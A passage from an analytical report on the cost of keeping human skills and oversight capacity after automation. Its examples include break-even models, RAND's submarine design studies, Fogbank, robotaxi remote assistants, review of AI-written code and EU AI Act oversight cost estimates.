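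The last row also assumes that the organisation still employs 139 people who know the work and can leave their other jobs at once. After automation, it may have kept only a few of them, and sampling can't preserve the skills of those who have left.

Vote counting also takes far fewer people for a manual check than for a full manual count. Shasta County in California considered hand-counting all of the estimated 53,000 ballots in a presidential primary. Its election chief estimated that this would take 375 extra staff and cost $658,925, or about $12 a ballot, according to *The Reality of Full Hand Counts* (2023) by the States United Democracy Center, a group critical of such counts. At that pace, a 5% audit like Wyoming's would need only about 19 people. Experienced staff in a mock election took 75 minutes to count 25 ballots, each with many contests.

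A county can find people to count ballots when it needs them. Gillespie County in Texas counted thousands of ballots by hand for a Republican primary in March 2024. Votebeat (2024), a news organisation that covers elections, found that the party had employed 350 people at $12 an hour, for more than 2,300 hours in total. The count was expensive, but the county did not have to keep the counters in practice between elections. A breast screening programme that had lost its second readers could not replace them this way, because radiologists need years of training.

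## Keeping skills or rebuilding them later: models and case histories

An organisation deciding whether to let a skill lapse has to consider how much money and time it would take to rebuild the skill, and how likely it is to need it again. Radiologists, for example, take much longer to replace than ballot counters.

### The break-even probability

Keeping a fallback is worthwhile on average if its yearly cost is lower than the yearly chance of needing it multiplied by the loss it would avoid:

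**C < p × (L₀ − L₁)**

C is the yearly cost of standby capacity, as before, and p is the chance of needing the fallback in a given year. L₀ is the loss from a failure without the fallback, and L₁ is the loss with it. Standby capacity breaks even when C equals the expected yearly loss it prevents, p × (L₀ − L₁), so the break-even probability is C ÷ (L₀ − L₁).

Suppose standby staff cost $1 million a year. If the automated system fails and nobody can do the work by hand, the organisation loses $2 million a month for 12 months and spends another $5 million rebuilding the skills, a total of $29 million. With standby staff, the same failure costs $2 million. The staff therefore save $27 million per failure, and the break-even probability of failure is 1/27, or about 3.7% a year. If the organisation expects a failure more often than once in 27 years, it should keep the staff.

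| Change to the example | Loss avoided | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $27 million | 3.7% |
| Rebuilding takes 3 months instead of 12 | $9 million | 11.1% |
| The standby staff succeed only half the time | $13.5 million | 7.4% |
| Standby costs $250,000 a year | $27 million | 0.9% |

The third row matters because people on standby can still fail, like the pilots who followed a faulty altimeter in Casner and colleagues' experiment. An organisation that has never tested its fallback doesn't know whether its break-even probability is 3.7% or twice that.

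The hardest number to estimate is p, the yearly chance of a failure. By the rule of three, ten years without a failure show only that p is probably below about 30%. An organisation would need about 80 failure-free years to be 95% confident that p is below 3.7%, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as tests or other users' experience of the same system.

The rule also compares averages, which is a mistake for an organisation that could not survive the loss. In the example, the failure would bankrupt a company with $20 million in reserve, so that company has reason to keep the fallback even if p is well below 3.7%, or to buy insurance, as Norsk Hydro did. The manager who decides may see less reason to keep the fallback, since someone who expects to change jobs in three years has about a 90% chance of leaving before a failure that happens on average once in 27 years.

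### Paying to keep capacity idle

The break-even rule assumes that the organisation decides once and knows p. In practice, the organisation can wait for better information, and it can reverse some decisions more cheaply than others. Economists have studied such decisions for mines and ships.

Brennan and Schwartz's *Evaluating Natural Resource Investments* (1985) values a copper mine that its owner can close, reopen or abandon. Closing and reopening cost money, and a closed mine needs upkeep. When the copper price falls below the running cost, the owner may still do best to keep the mine open for a while, because the price could recover and the money spent on closing would then be wasted. Similarly, the owner of a closed mine should wait until the price is well above the running cost before reopening, because the price could fall again.

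Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies the idea to oil tankers, which owners can lay up, reactivate or scrap. Laying up a ship makes sense only if its upkeep is cheap and reactivating it costs much less than buying a new one. By paying for upkeep, the owner keeps the option to sail the ship again, which is worth more when freight rates are harder to predict.

Standby capacity works in a similar way. Recurrent training is the upkeep, and the rebuild cost is what the organisation pays to restore a skill it has abandoned. Suppose the company in the example thinks its system's annual chance of failure is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The average is 3%, which is below the break-even probability, so under the simple rule the company would cut the standby staff.

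But suppose the company will know the true figure in a year and is planning for ten years. On average, keeping the staff for the first year costs $190,000 more than it saves. If the chance turns out to be low, the company lets them go. If it turns out to be 5%, the company keeps them for nine more years and gains $350,000 a year, or $3.15 million in total. On average, waiting is worth about $1.4 million more than cutting immediately. A company that had already cut the staff would not rebuild even if the chance turned out to be 5%, because it would spend $5 million to gain $3.15 million.

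The result depends on the cost of rebuilding. If the company could rebuild for less than about $380,000, it would do better to cut the staff now and rehire if necessary. The result also depends on learning something about the failure rate within the year, which the company can't do from its own record. The combined record of 100 similar companies using the same system would be informative, because they would have about one failure a year in total if the rate were 1% and about five if it were 5%.

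Unlike a laid-up tanker, people can resign, so an organisation that pays for their practice may lose both the people and the money.

### A model of which workers to keep in practice

Singh and colleagues' June 2026 model includes both the loss of unused skill and the chance that workers leave. In it, a firm uses an AI system for a task over two periods. When the AI functions, it does the task better than the worker, but sometimes it fails and the worker has to do the task alone. Capability is how good the AI's output is when it functions, and reliability is how often it functions. The firm chooses the level of engagement, which is how much of the work it routes through the worker.

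Engagement costs output now, because the worker is less good than the AI, but it changes the worker's skill later:

**next skill = s + (1 − f) × [e × (φf + γ) − γ] × (a − s)**

Here s is the worker's skill, a is the AI's capability, f is the chance that the AI fails, and e is engagement, all between 0 and 1. Idle skill erodes at rate γ, and engaged workers learn at rate φ. Workers learn fastest when the AI sometimes works and sometimes fails, because they need both good output to learn from and failures to practise on.

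In one of the numerical examples, γ is 0.3, φ is 0.5 and the AI's failure rate, f, is 45%. A worker who starts with a skill of 0.20 rises to 0.24 with full engagement and falls to 0.15 with none. Skill stays constant when engagement equals γ ÷ (φf + γ), which is 57% in this example. The formula expresses Bainbridge's argument that operators need more practice as automation becomes more reliable. Keeping skill constant would take 92% engagement if the AI failed 5% of the time, and 98% if it failed 1% of the time.

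These percentages are not a guide to budgets, because Singh and colleagues picked the values to illustrate the theory and the model has no simulators or courses, so workers can practise only on the job. At Tatel's rates of skill decay, monthly practice took about 5% of paid time. The model also assumes that workers at least as good as the AI lose no skill when they stop working, which the experiments on skill decay contradict.

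A firm whose workers cannot leave engages them only to have a fallback. It picks a target skill and brings workers up to it. In the example, the target is about 0.25, half the AI's capability. The firm fully engages workers who start below about 0.22 and does not engage those who start above about 0.29. The least skilled workers get the most engagement because they gain the most skill from it and because, in the model, an extra unit of skill raises wages less at the bottom of the scale.

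The firm cares about the AI's future reliability but not its future capability. When the AI works, the worker's skill makes no difference to the firm, so an AI that produces better output doesn't change the value of a fallback. An AI that fails less often reduces it. The firm engages nobody unless the AI's chance of failure in the second period exceeds

**δ ÷ [β × (φf + γ)]**

where δ measures the output that engagement costs, β is the discount on future money and f is the chance of failure in the first period. This is another break-even probability, the cost of practice divided by what it achieves. With the example's values of 0.05 for δ and 0.95 for β, it is about 10%.

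That is higher than the 3.7% in the first example mainly because a failure in the model causes only a loss of output while the AI is down, not deaths or a year-long plant shutdown. The conclusion that firms should let skills go as AI becomes more reliable therefore applies better to routine office work than to functions where a rare failure is very expensive.

### When trained workers can leave

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms in a competitive market will not pay for training that workers can use anywhere. A worker with a portable skill can get a raise by threatening to leave, so the employer never recovers the cost. Workers pay for such training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. Firms share the cost only when a skill is useful mainly to them.

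American reactor operators fit Becker's argument well, since their licences are tied to one plant and that plant pays for their training. Radiologists and programmers can take their skills to another employer far more easily, so by his reasoning employers will spend too little on those skills.

Singh and colleagues add a second firm to their model and let workers choose between the two. Both firms pay the same wage for the same skill, as employers with fixed salary bands do, so they compete for workers by offering jobs that build skill. This gives them a reason to engage workers even when no fallback is needed. The reason is strongest for skilled workers, because engaging them loses less output and additional skill adds more to their future wages. Among workers who are still worse than the AI, a firm may therefore switch from engaging the weakest most to engaging the best most.

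Greater AI capability now increases engagement, because people can learn more from a better system. Greater reliability can now increase or reduce it. In one example, engagement was highest when the AI failed about half the time.

If workers care little about the skills a job builds, the result is close to Becker's, and each firm engages workers less than a firm whose workers cannot leave. One firm can also benefit from the other's training. In another example, one firm engages its workers fully, while the other doesn't engage its workers at all and then hires from the same pool in the second period. The firm that trained nobody earns 7.73 per worker, compared with 7.47 for the firm that trained its workers.

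This matters for organisations that plan to rehire if they need a skill again, because that plan depends on somebody else paying to train people. The paper is theoretical, with numerical examples but no field data, so it shows which effects are possible but not how large they are. Its prediction that firms will favour their best workers when staff can leave is testable, but Singh and colleagues did not test it.

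### Submarine designers between designs

*Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), a study by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, compares keeping the skills of the submarine design workforce with rebuilding them later. At the time, the US Navy had no new nuclear submarine design under way or about to start, for the first time since the 1950s. RAND expected the next design, a replacement for the Ohio-class ballistic-missile submarines, to begin in 2014, take 15 years and need about 35 million hours of work.

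Two shipyards could design it, Electric Boat and Northrop Grumman's yard at Newport News. RAND simulated each yard's workforce, assuming that yard did the whole design. In the simulation, designers joined, left, retired and became more productive with experience, and the yard paid for hiring, training and dismissals. RAND then varied the number of people the yard kept during the gap.

If Electric Boat or Newport News kept only the people it needed for other work, the next design would take longer than planned, by about three years at Electric Boat or seven at Newport News. The cheapest plan was to keep about 800 designers and engineers at Electric Boat or about 1,050 at Newport News, including those with other work to do.

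| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and engineers kept | 800 | 1,050 |
| Extra years of work to pay for in the gap | 3,000 | 4,400 |
| Cost of filling the gap | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Gap plus new design | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| New design after letting the team shrink | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Net saving | 10% | 36% |
| Net saving with future money discounted at 3% a year | 4% | 26% |

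When RAND counted all of each yard's design work over the period, net savings were about $600 million at Electric Boat and $2.5 billion at Newport News. Newport News would save more because its work on a new aircraft carrier would end around 2015, leaving fewer experienced people to rebuild from.

RAND assumed that the Navy would go ahead with the submarine, so the only uncertainty was when the skill would be needed. If the Navy cancelled it, the money spent during the gap would be wasted. RAND's figures imply that spending $0.6 billion during the gap at Electric Boat makes the design about $1 billion cheaper, so it pays off only if the chance of going ahead is above about 60%. At Newport News the break-even probability is about 30%. Discounting raises these probabilities to roughly 80% and 43%. Each extra year of delay also costs about $100 million at Electric Boat and $150 million at Newport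 News.

The savings depend heavily on the assumption that each 1% of delay adds 1% to the design's cost. RAND took this from four earlier submarine programmes, in which the relationship varied a lot. The shipyards supplied the figures for hiring, productivity and resignations and stood to receive the money for keeping designers, although RAND checked the figures against other yards. With more favourable assumptions about the workforce, the cheapest number of designers to keep fell to 650 at Electric Boat and 750 at Newport News, and with less favourable ones it rose to 1,000 and 1,300. RAND warned that its cost estimates were suitable for comparing strategies but not for setting budgets.

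RAND also assumed that designers who support existing submarines could not train newcomers for a new design, which probably overstates the cost of letting the team shrink. But RAND did not price the risk that a yard would leave the business or that young engineers would avoid an industry with long gaps.

RAND estimated that the Navy would need to spend an extra $30 million to $35 million a year to keep a core group of its own designers at its Carderock centre, which works on hulls and on mechanical and electrical systems. Staff there charge their time to specific programmes, so without a submarine to design, they would move to other projects or leave. Over a seven-year gap, the total would be $210 million to $245 million. RAND did not calculate how much this spending would save later, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the shipyards.

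Splitting submarine design work evenly between two yards, so that both could still do it, would cost 3% to 9% more than giving it all to one yard, or 30% to 37% more if sharing made the work a quarter larger. The extra money would keep a second yard available if the first failed or left the business.

### Finding the designers something to do

RAND's plan works only if the 800 or 1,050 people have work that keeps them in practice. The summary of *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) describes this requirement as an important drawback. Both shipyards believed that designers who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their proficiency at new design.

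RAND considered several kinds of substitute work. Designers could improve the Virginia class, the attack submarine then in production, but upgrades rarely change the hull or the mechanical layout. They could design submarines that the Navy would not build, but a typical team for that has only 25 to 50 people and would get no feedback from construction. Work on surface ships would run out before 2014, and few countries would buy an expensive American diesel submarine. None of the substitutes involved designing and building a complete submarine, so designers would get little practice in making all its systems work together.

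The problem was similar in Britain, where one shipyard, at Barrow-in-Furness, designs and builds nuclear submarines. Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005), in *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base*, estimated that Britain needed about 200 people to preserve its design expertise. Some specialties needed only a few people, while marine engineering and systems engineering needed about two dozen each. Upgrades, conceptual designs and unmanned underwater vehicles together would not provide quite enough work for the 200, and not all of that work would be the right kind.

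The British core is much smaller than RAND's American numbers because it is meant to preserve the knowledge and teach others. Its two hundred people cannot design a submarine on schedule without a lot of hiring. RAND's numbers also include enough people to start quickly.

RAND preferred to close the gap by starting the next design in 2009 and spreading it over 20 years. The gap would then cost only about $50 million at Electric Boat or $15 million at Newport News. The total would be $2.9 billion at either yard, 17% less than the cheapest 15-year plan at Electric Boat and 22% less at Newport News. A slower design has higher overheads and may be out of date by the time the submarine enters service, but the designers would be doing the work they need to practise.

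Another way to fill the gap was to share design work with Britain, which might need designers for its next submarine at the right time. The two navies later developed a common missile compartment for their next ballistic-missile submarines.

### Astute: a lapse in design skill

Britain let its submarine design skills erode. The Vanguard programme ended in the late 1980s, and the programme for the next class, Astute, began in 1992. According to RAND, nobody paid enough attention to keeping designers in between. The Ministry of Defence also let its own design expertise decline, mainly because it wanted to shift responsibility to private companies.

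By 2005 the Astute programme was three years late and almost $2 billion over its original budget. Construction had begun before the design was ready, and at one point the builders had to stop and wait for it. Electric Boat supplied people and services to help finish the drawings, so Britain got some of the missing skill from an ally.

RAND thought lost expertise was one of several causes of the overrun. Its comparison of four submarine programmes shows why it is hard to say how much lost expertise contributed.

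| Programme | Growth in design cost | Growth in design time |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (US) | 42% | 45% |
| Seawolf (US) | 212% | 107% |
| Virginia (US) | 12% | 12% |
| Astute (UK) | 112% | 84% |

The US had never had a gap between submarine designs, yet its Seawolf programme overran by more than Britain's Astute programme. An experienced team can therefore still do badly on a difficult design. The Virginia programme suggests that a team with recent practice can do very well, but that programme also used a new process that brought builders into the design early.

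Evidence from factories suggests that organisations retain some of their know-how when production stops. RAND's study cites earlier RAND research on 11 aircraft programmes that restarted production after a gap. The first aircraft after the restart took more hours to build than the last one before the gap, but fewer than the programme's first. Deliveries resumed about 10 to 40 months after the restart. RAND thought design might suffer more than production, because production skills mature in three or four years, while about 10% of the technical skills in submarine design require ten years of experience.

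RAND received usable replies from 32 parts suppliers with significant submarine design work, and two-thirds of those suppliers thought they could build up a design team within a year. Three-quarters earned less than half their revenue from submarines, so paid work for other customers kept their designers in practice. The one-year estimates are the companies' own forecasts, and eight of the companies showed more than one sign of risk, such as an ageing workforce.

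### Fogbank: when the recipe is missing

Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by Trident missiles. The US made it in the 1980s and then stopped. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, it found that it no longer knew how to make the material. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The problem delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and added $69 million to its cost.

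The Fogbank figures don't clearly show that letting skills lapse is a mistake, though people often cite the case as proof. Production had stopped for about two decades, so the extra cost of restarting it was roughly $3.5 million for each year of the gap. At $200,000 per person, that would pay for about 17 people, but not for the plant they would need for practice. Unless the delay itself was very costly, a standing production team may not have been worth the money.

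Better records would have cost much less, though they might not have been enough. According to a 2009 account in *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original process depended on an impurity in one of the raw materials, which modern purification removed. The original workers did not know that the impurity mattered, so neither a good manual nor an interview with a retired worker would have revealed it. Making a small batch every few years might have, because the batches would have gone wrong while people who had made good ones were still around.

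### Where rebuilding was cheap

The US Navy's return to navigating by the stars took far less effort. The Naval Academy dropped the subject in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary. It resumed the lessons in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam satellite signals or attack the computers that use them. The new instruction took only a few hours.

The Navy could recover celestial navigation because others had preserved it. Merchant ship officers still had to learn it, the US Merchant Marine Academy still taught it, governments still published the yearly tables of star positions that navigators need, and textbooks had covered the method for generations. But a few hours of teaching gives officers only a basic understanding, and finding a ship's position quickly from a moving deck takes regular practice. Recovering the knowledge was cheap, but the Navy would still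 have to pay to keep people proficient.

The payments company Klarna partly reversed its automation of customer service just as quickly. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but kept the AI assistant for most of the work.

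Klarna has not published the cost of this reversal, and the figure of 700 agents is its own claim. But customer service agents are relatively cheap to replace, because they need weeks of training rather than years and many other companies employ them. If Klarna could restore its service in a month or two, its break-even probability for keeping a standby team would be much higher than 3.7%, and letting the agents go may have been reasonable even though it later needed some of them.

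Hiring experienced people later depends on what other companies do. Klarna could hire experienced agents in 2025 because most companies still employed people to answer customers. If they had all replaced their agents at the same time and later needed them back, they would have competed for a shrinking group of experienced people. In Singh and colleagues' example, the firm that doesn't train workers would face the same problem if the other firm stopped training too.

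## Human staffing behind AI systems in use

Many companies that run AI systems still pay people to assist or check them. Robotaxi companies employ remote staff who advise cars in confusing situations, and software companies ask engineers to review AI-written code. These companies staff for normal operation, so their staffing numbers help estimate the cost of supervision but are a poor guide to whether people could take back the whole function.

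### Remote assistants for robotaxis

In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles.

Keeping Waymo's 70 remote assistance posts filled around the clock takes about 340 FTE, at 4.9 FTE per post and before any training. The assistants are on duty for a total of 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. If an hour of their time costs $40, remote assistance costs Waymo about $1.18 a ride. The true figure is probably lower, because about half of the assistants work in the Philippines.

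Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles, and a car was in contact with an assistant 2% to 4% of the time, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023). Its chief executive confirmed that the cars relied on remote staff after Cruise grounded its fleet in 2023 because of a serious collision.

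| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per assistant on duty | 15 to 20 | 43 |
| FTE per vehicle, around the clock | 0.25 to 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Cost per vehicle per day, at $40 an hour | $48 to $64 | $22 |

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Waymo's 3,000 vehicles include cars that are charging or parked, while Cruise may have counted only the cars in service.

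Cruise's figures also show that little of this was spare capacity. Each assistant covered 15 to 20 cars that each needed help 2% to 4% of the time, so an assistant was busy for about 30% to 80% of a shift. The cars generated work for assistants all day, unlike a reactor crew's job of watching a plant that runs itself.

Remote assistants are a small share of the staff who support robotaxis. Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, according to a New York Times report quoted on DSHR's Blog (2023), a personal blog. If Cruise filled its assistant posts around the clock, assistants made up about a fifth of those workers. The blogger estimated that the staff and equipment cost $306 per vehicle per day, assuming the workers earned what Uber drivers earn. Waymo also describes its assistants as a small share of the staff supporting its fleet. The others include mechanics, electricians and cleaners,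 and most of those jobs would exist at any taxi company.

Waymo's ratio of vehicles to assistants has probably changed since February. The company had roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing Semafor). At 43 vehicles per assistant, 20,000 cars would need about 470 posts. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves.

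### What remote staff may and may not do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and the replies describe a job with limited powers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says its remote specialists can advise a truck but cannot steer, brake or accelerate it. If nobody answers a truck's request for help, it should still carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

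Waymo's assistants also only give advice, and they do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends a question, an assistant answers within seconds, and the car decides whether to use the answer. A specially trained team in the US can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but it had never done this outside training when Waymo replied to Markey. Tesla lets its staff drive a car by remote control at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

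The companies have therefore automated most of the task of shutting down, as Bainbridge recommended for processes that are simple to stop. But a car can stop in an unsafe place. During a large power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, many robotaxis sat still in the middle of busy streets, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo said its cars had sent a spike of requests for remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic signals. The backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion, so the number of staff available was part of the problem.

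A failure that affected every car at once would overwhelm the staff even more. If all 3,000 of Waymo's cars asked for help together and each request took one minute, 70 assistants would need 43 minutes to answer them all. Waymo can shift work between its four centres if one goes down, and call in more assistants. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can put fewer cars on the road when the staff are overloaded. This saves the cost of extra staff, but Zoox loses the fares those cars would have earned.

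The staff also need to be competent at oversight, because the car may follow bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The case casts doubt on every company's assurance to Markey that its vehicles would ignore unsafe suggestions. One incident does not show how often this happens, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Without Waymo's figure, outsiders cannot tell whether its 70 assistants are more than it needs on an ordinary day or barely enough.

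Training for these jobs is short compared with a reactor operator's 18 to 24 months. Cruise trained its assistants for two weeks, and Motional, another robotaxi developer, takes about 60 days. Waymo recertifies its assistants every six months, about as often as an airline captain trains, and takes those who make a mistake off live work until they have had more training. Waymo does not give the hours for recertification or retraining, so the share of paid time they take up is unknown.

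Breaks may cost more than recurrent training. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its assistants ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. They spend just under seven hours of an 8.25-hour working day at the screen, so keeping one seat occupied takes about 1.2 people on site. Aurora runs 12-hour shifts, which need fewer handovers but require people to concentrate for much longer.

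These staff could not replace the software that drives the cars. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. At an average of 15 mph, covering that distance would take human drivers about 267,000 hours, the work of 7,700 full-time drivers. Waymo has less than 5% as many assistants, and they cannot drive the cars remotely. Without the software, its passengers would have to rely on the taxi and ride-hailing drivers who still work in the same cities, whom Waymo does not pay.

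### Reviewing code that AI writes

Software companies have kept far more people involved in the work. Google's chief executive, cited by Singh and colleagues, said that about three-quarters of the company's new code is now AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from about half in late 2025. The amount of code engineers have to check has therefore grown quickly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague usually reviews before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

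| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share where a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months. AI explains only part of the increase, and the main estimate from He and colleagues is that it raised a developer's output by about 46%. Whatever the cause, each reviewer had about twice the load, because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

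The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests that received a comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The amount of careful review per person seems to have stayed fixed while the volume of code grew much larger.

A silent approval is only a rough sign of shallow checking, because a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing wrong. The waiting times suggest that careful review had become the bottleneck. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company sped up overall by letting more changes skip this kind of review.

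It is not clear that the company lost anything by dropping some reviews. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug after merging AI-written code than to add a feature. If the old reviews caught few serious errors, dropping some was a sensible saving. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. Reviewing also teaches engineers how the program works, which they would need to know to judge the AI's output later.

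The company could afford to restore its old level of review. To get comments on 39% of pull requests again, it would need about eight more reviews with comments per developer per month. If each takes half an hour, that is four hours a month, or 2.7% of paid time, which is at the top of the range for airline pilots' recurrent training. At $100 an hour, this would cost $400 per developer, less than half of the $856 per developer the company spent in April 2026 on Claude Code, its main AI coding tool. The cost could be higher, because developers now submit larger changes, which may take longer to read.

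This company offered unusually favourable conditions for AI, with no limit on developers' spending on the tools, so the review load has probably risen less elsewhere. Surveys suggest that increases are still common. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These figures are self-reported, and reviewers who feel overloaded may be more likely to answer such a survey.

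*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell for all kinds of pull requests, including those without traceable AI use.

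He and colleagues saw something similar. Among changes by the same developer in the same month, people were as likely to review the AI-written ones as the rest. If AI-written code takes up reviewers' time, human-written code also gets less of their attention, so a budget for supervising AI would have to cover review of all the code.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with an AI tool received no comment or review from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although newcomers' work usually needs the most checking.

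Reviewers have also started to use AI to review code. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1% of developers had no experience of AI review, and 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Most of them also check whether the AI's comments are valid, so the tool removes some oversight work but also adds some.

Developers are much closer than robotaxi assistants to being able to do the automated work themselves, because they wrote code by hand until recently. If He and colleagues' company lost its AI tools, its developers could at best return to about 21 pull requests a month, 48% of their present output. They might manage less, because AI now writes about 90% of the company's pull requests and reviewing code gives people little practice at writing it.

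### What the EU expected oversight to cost

EU law will require some of this supervision. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, avoid relying on them too readily, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone who can do the work without the system.

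The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that users of a high-risk system would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. It drew on a study by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. That study estimated that oversight makes up roughly €7,800 of the total compliance cost of about €29,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop.

At €40 an hour, the Commission's range pays for 125 to 200 hours a year, or 7% to 11% of one FTE. In 200 hours, one person could check 800 cases at 15 minutes each. By the rule of three, finding no errors in those cases would show only that the error rate is probably below about 1 in 270. Filling one seat around the clock would cost about €350,000 a year, more than 40 times the top of the range. The estimate therefore fits a system that someone checks for part of each week, such as one that ranks job applicants,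 much better than one that needs constant watching.

Critics at the time mostly argued about the total cost. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft law, claimed in 2021 that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, based on the study's figure of 17% of development cost. The CEPS researchers replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems at companies that had none of the required measures. Many companies already had people checking their systems, so their extra cost would be lower.

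A single average also does not account for volume. The estimate is the same for a bank that uses a system for 500 loans a year and one that uses it for 500,000, although reviewing every rejected applicant would cost the second bank up to a thousand times as much. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in 2026, so these estimates remain forecasts.

### People kept for escalated customer calls

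Companies talk about replacing staff with AI most often in customer service, but they seldom report separately how many people they keep for difficult cases. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had allowed the company to cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The remaining staff handle both escalated cases and the ordinary work that the AI does not handle, so they are not all standby capacity. Salesforce also sells these AI agents, so it has a reason to present the cut as a success.

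Klarna said in 2024 that its assistant handled two-thirds of its customer service chats. If that was the work of 700 agents, as the company claimed, and every chat took the same time, the remaining third would need about 350 people. If the assistant failed, they could handle only a third of the total volume. The real number is probably higher, because the chats that reach a person are usually harder and take longer.

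## Estimated costs of manual, oversight and shutdown competence compared

Airlines, power plants and AI companies pay for different mixtures of manual, oversight and shutdown competence, so their figures do not show how the three costs compare within one organisation, but an invented example can. Suppose 100 people used to spend 180,000 hours a year handling a million cases, such as insurance claims, which is about 11 minutes per case. An AI system now handles all of them.

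Costs in this example are in FTE, and one FTE equals 1% of the function's former payroll. The numbers are illustrative, and a real organisation would have to use its own volumes, hours and sample sizes.

### Manual competence

If the organisation wants to be able to handle 30% of the cases by hand, perhaps the most urgent ones, it has to keep 30 people who can do the work. The cost depends mainly on what those people do the rest of the time.

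| Arrangement for the 30 people | Practice per person per year | Cost in FTE |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | Any amount | 30 |
| Other jobs, training one week in six like reactor operators | 300 hours | 5.0 |
| Other jobs, one eight-hour session a month | 96 hours | 1.6 |
| Other jobs, two to six training days like airline pilots | 16 to 48 hours | 0.3 to 0.8 |

Paying 30 people to stand by makes sense only if the work cannot stop for the few hours it takes to call people in from other jobs. Insurance claims can usually wait a day or two.

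Training one week in six is appropriate for teams that diagnose unfamiliar faults and whose mistakes could be disastrous. Monthly sessions are appropriate for work that depends on judgement and remembered procedures, such as deciding a disputed claim, because those skills can fade within weeks.

The airline figure is low, but pilots' training days come on top of hundreds of hours a year in the aircraft. Two to six days is probably enough only for people whose other job uses most of the same skills. A former claims handler who now deals with customers' complaints about claims might qualify, but one who moved to marketing would lose much more skill between sessions. If new recruits can learn the work in a few days, as with counting ballots, the organisation may not need to keep anyone in practice.

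At first the 30 people are former staff who already know the work, but later the organisation has to train replacements. If training costs a quarter of a year's pay per person and each replacement stays five years, training adds 1.5 FTE a year, about as much as monthly practice.

### AI-free practice quotas

An organisation can build practice into ordinary work with a quota, a minimum amount of work that people must do without AI. Singh and colleagues list several versions that institutions use. Some ban AI in certain settings, or give newcomers access only after they have handled a set number of cases unaided. Others widen access in stages, or have workers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

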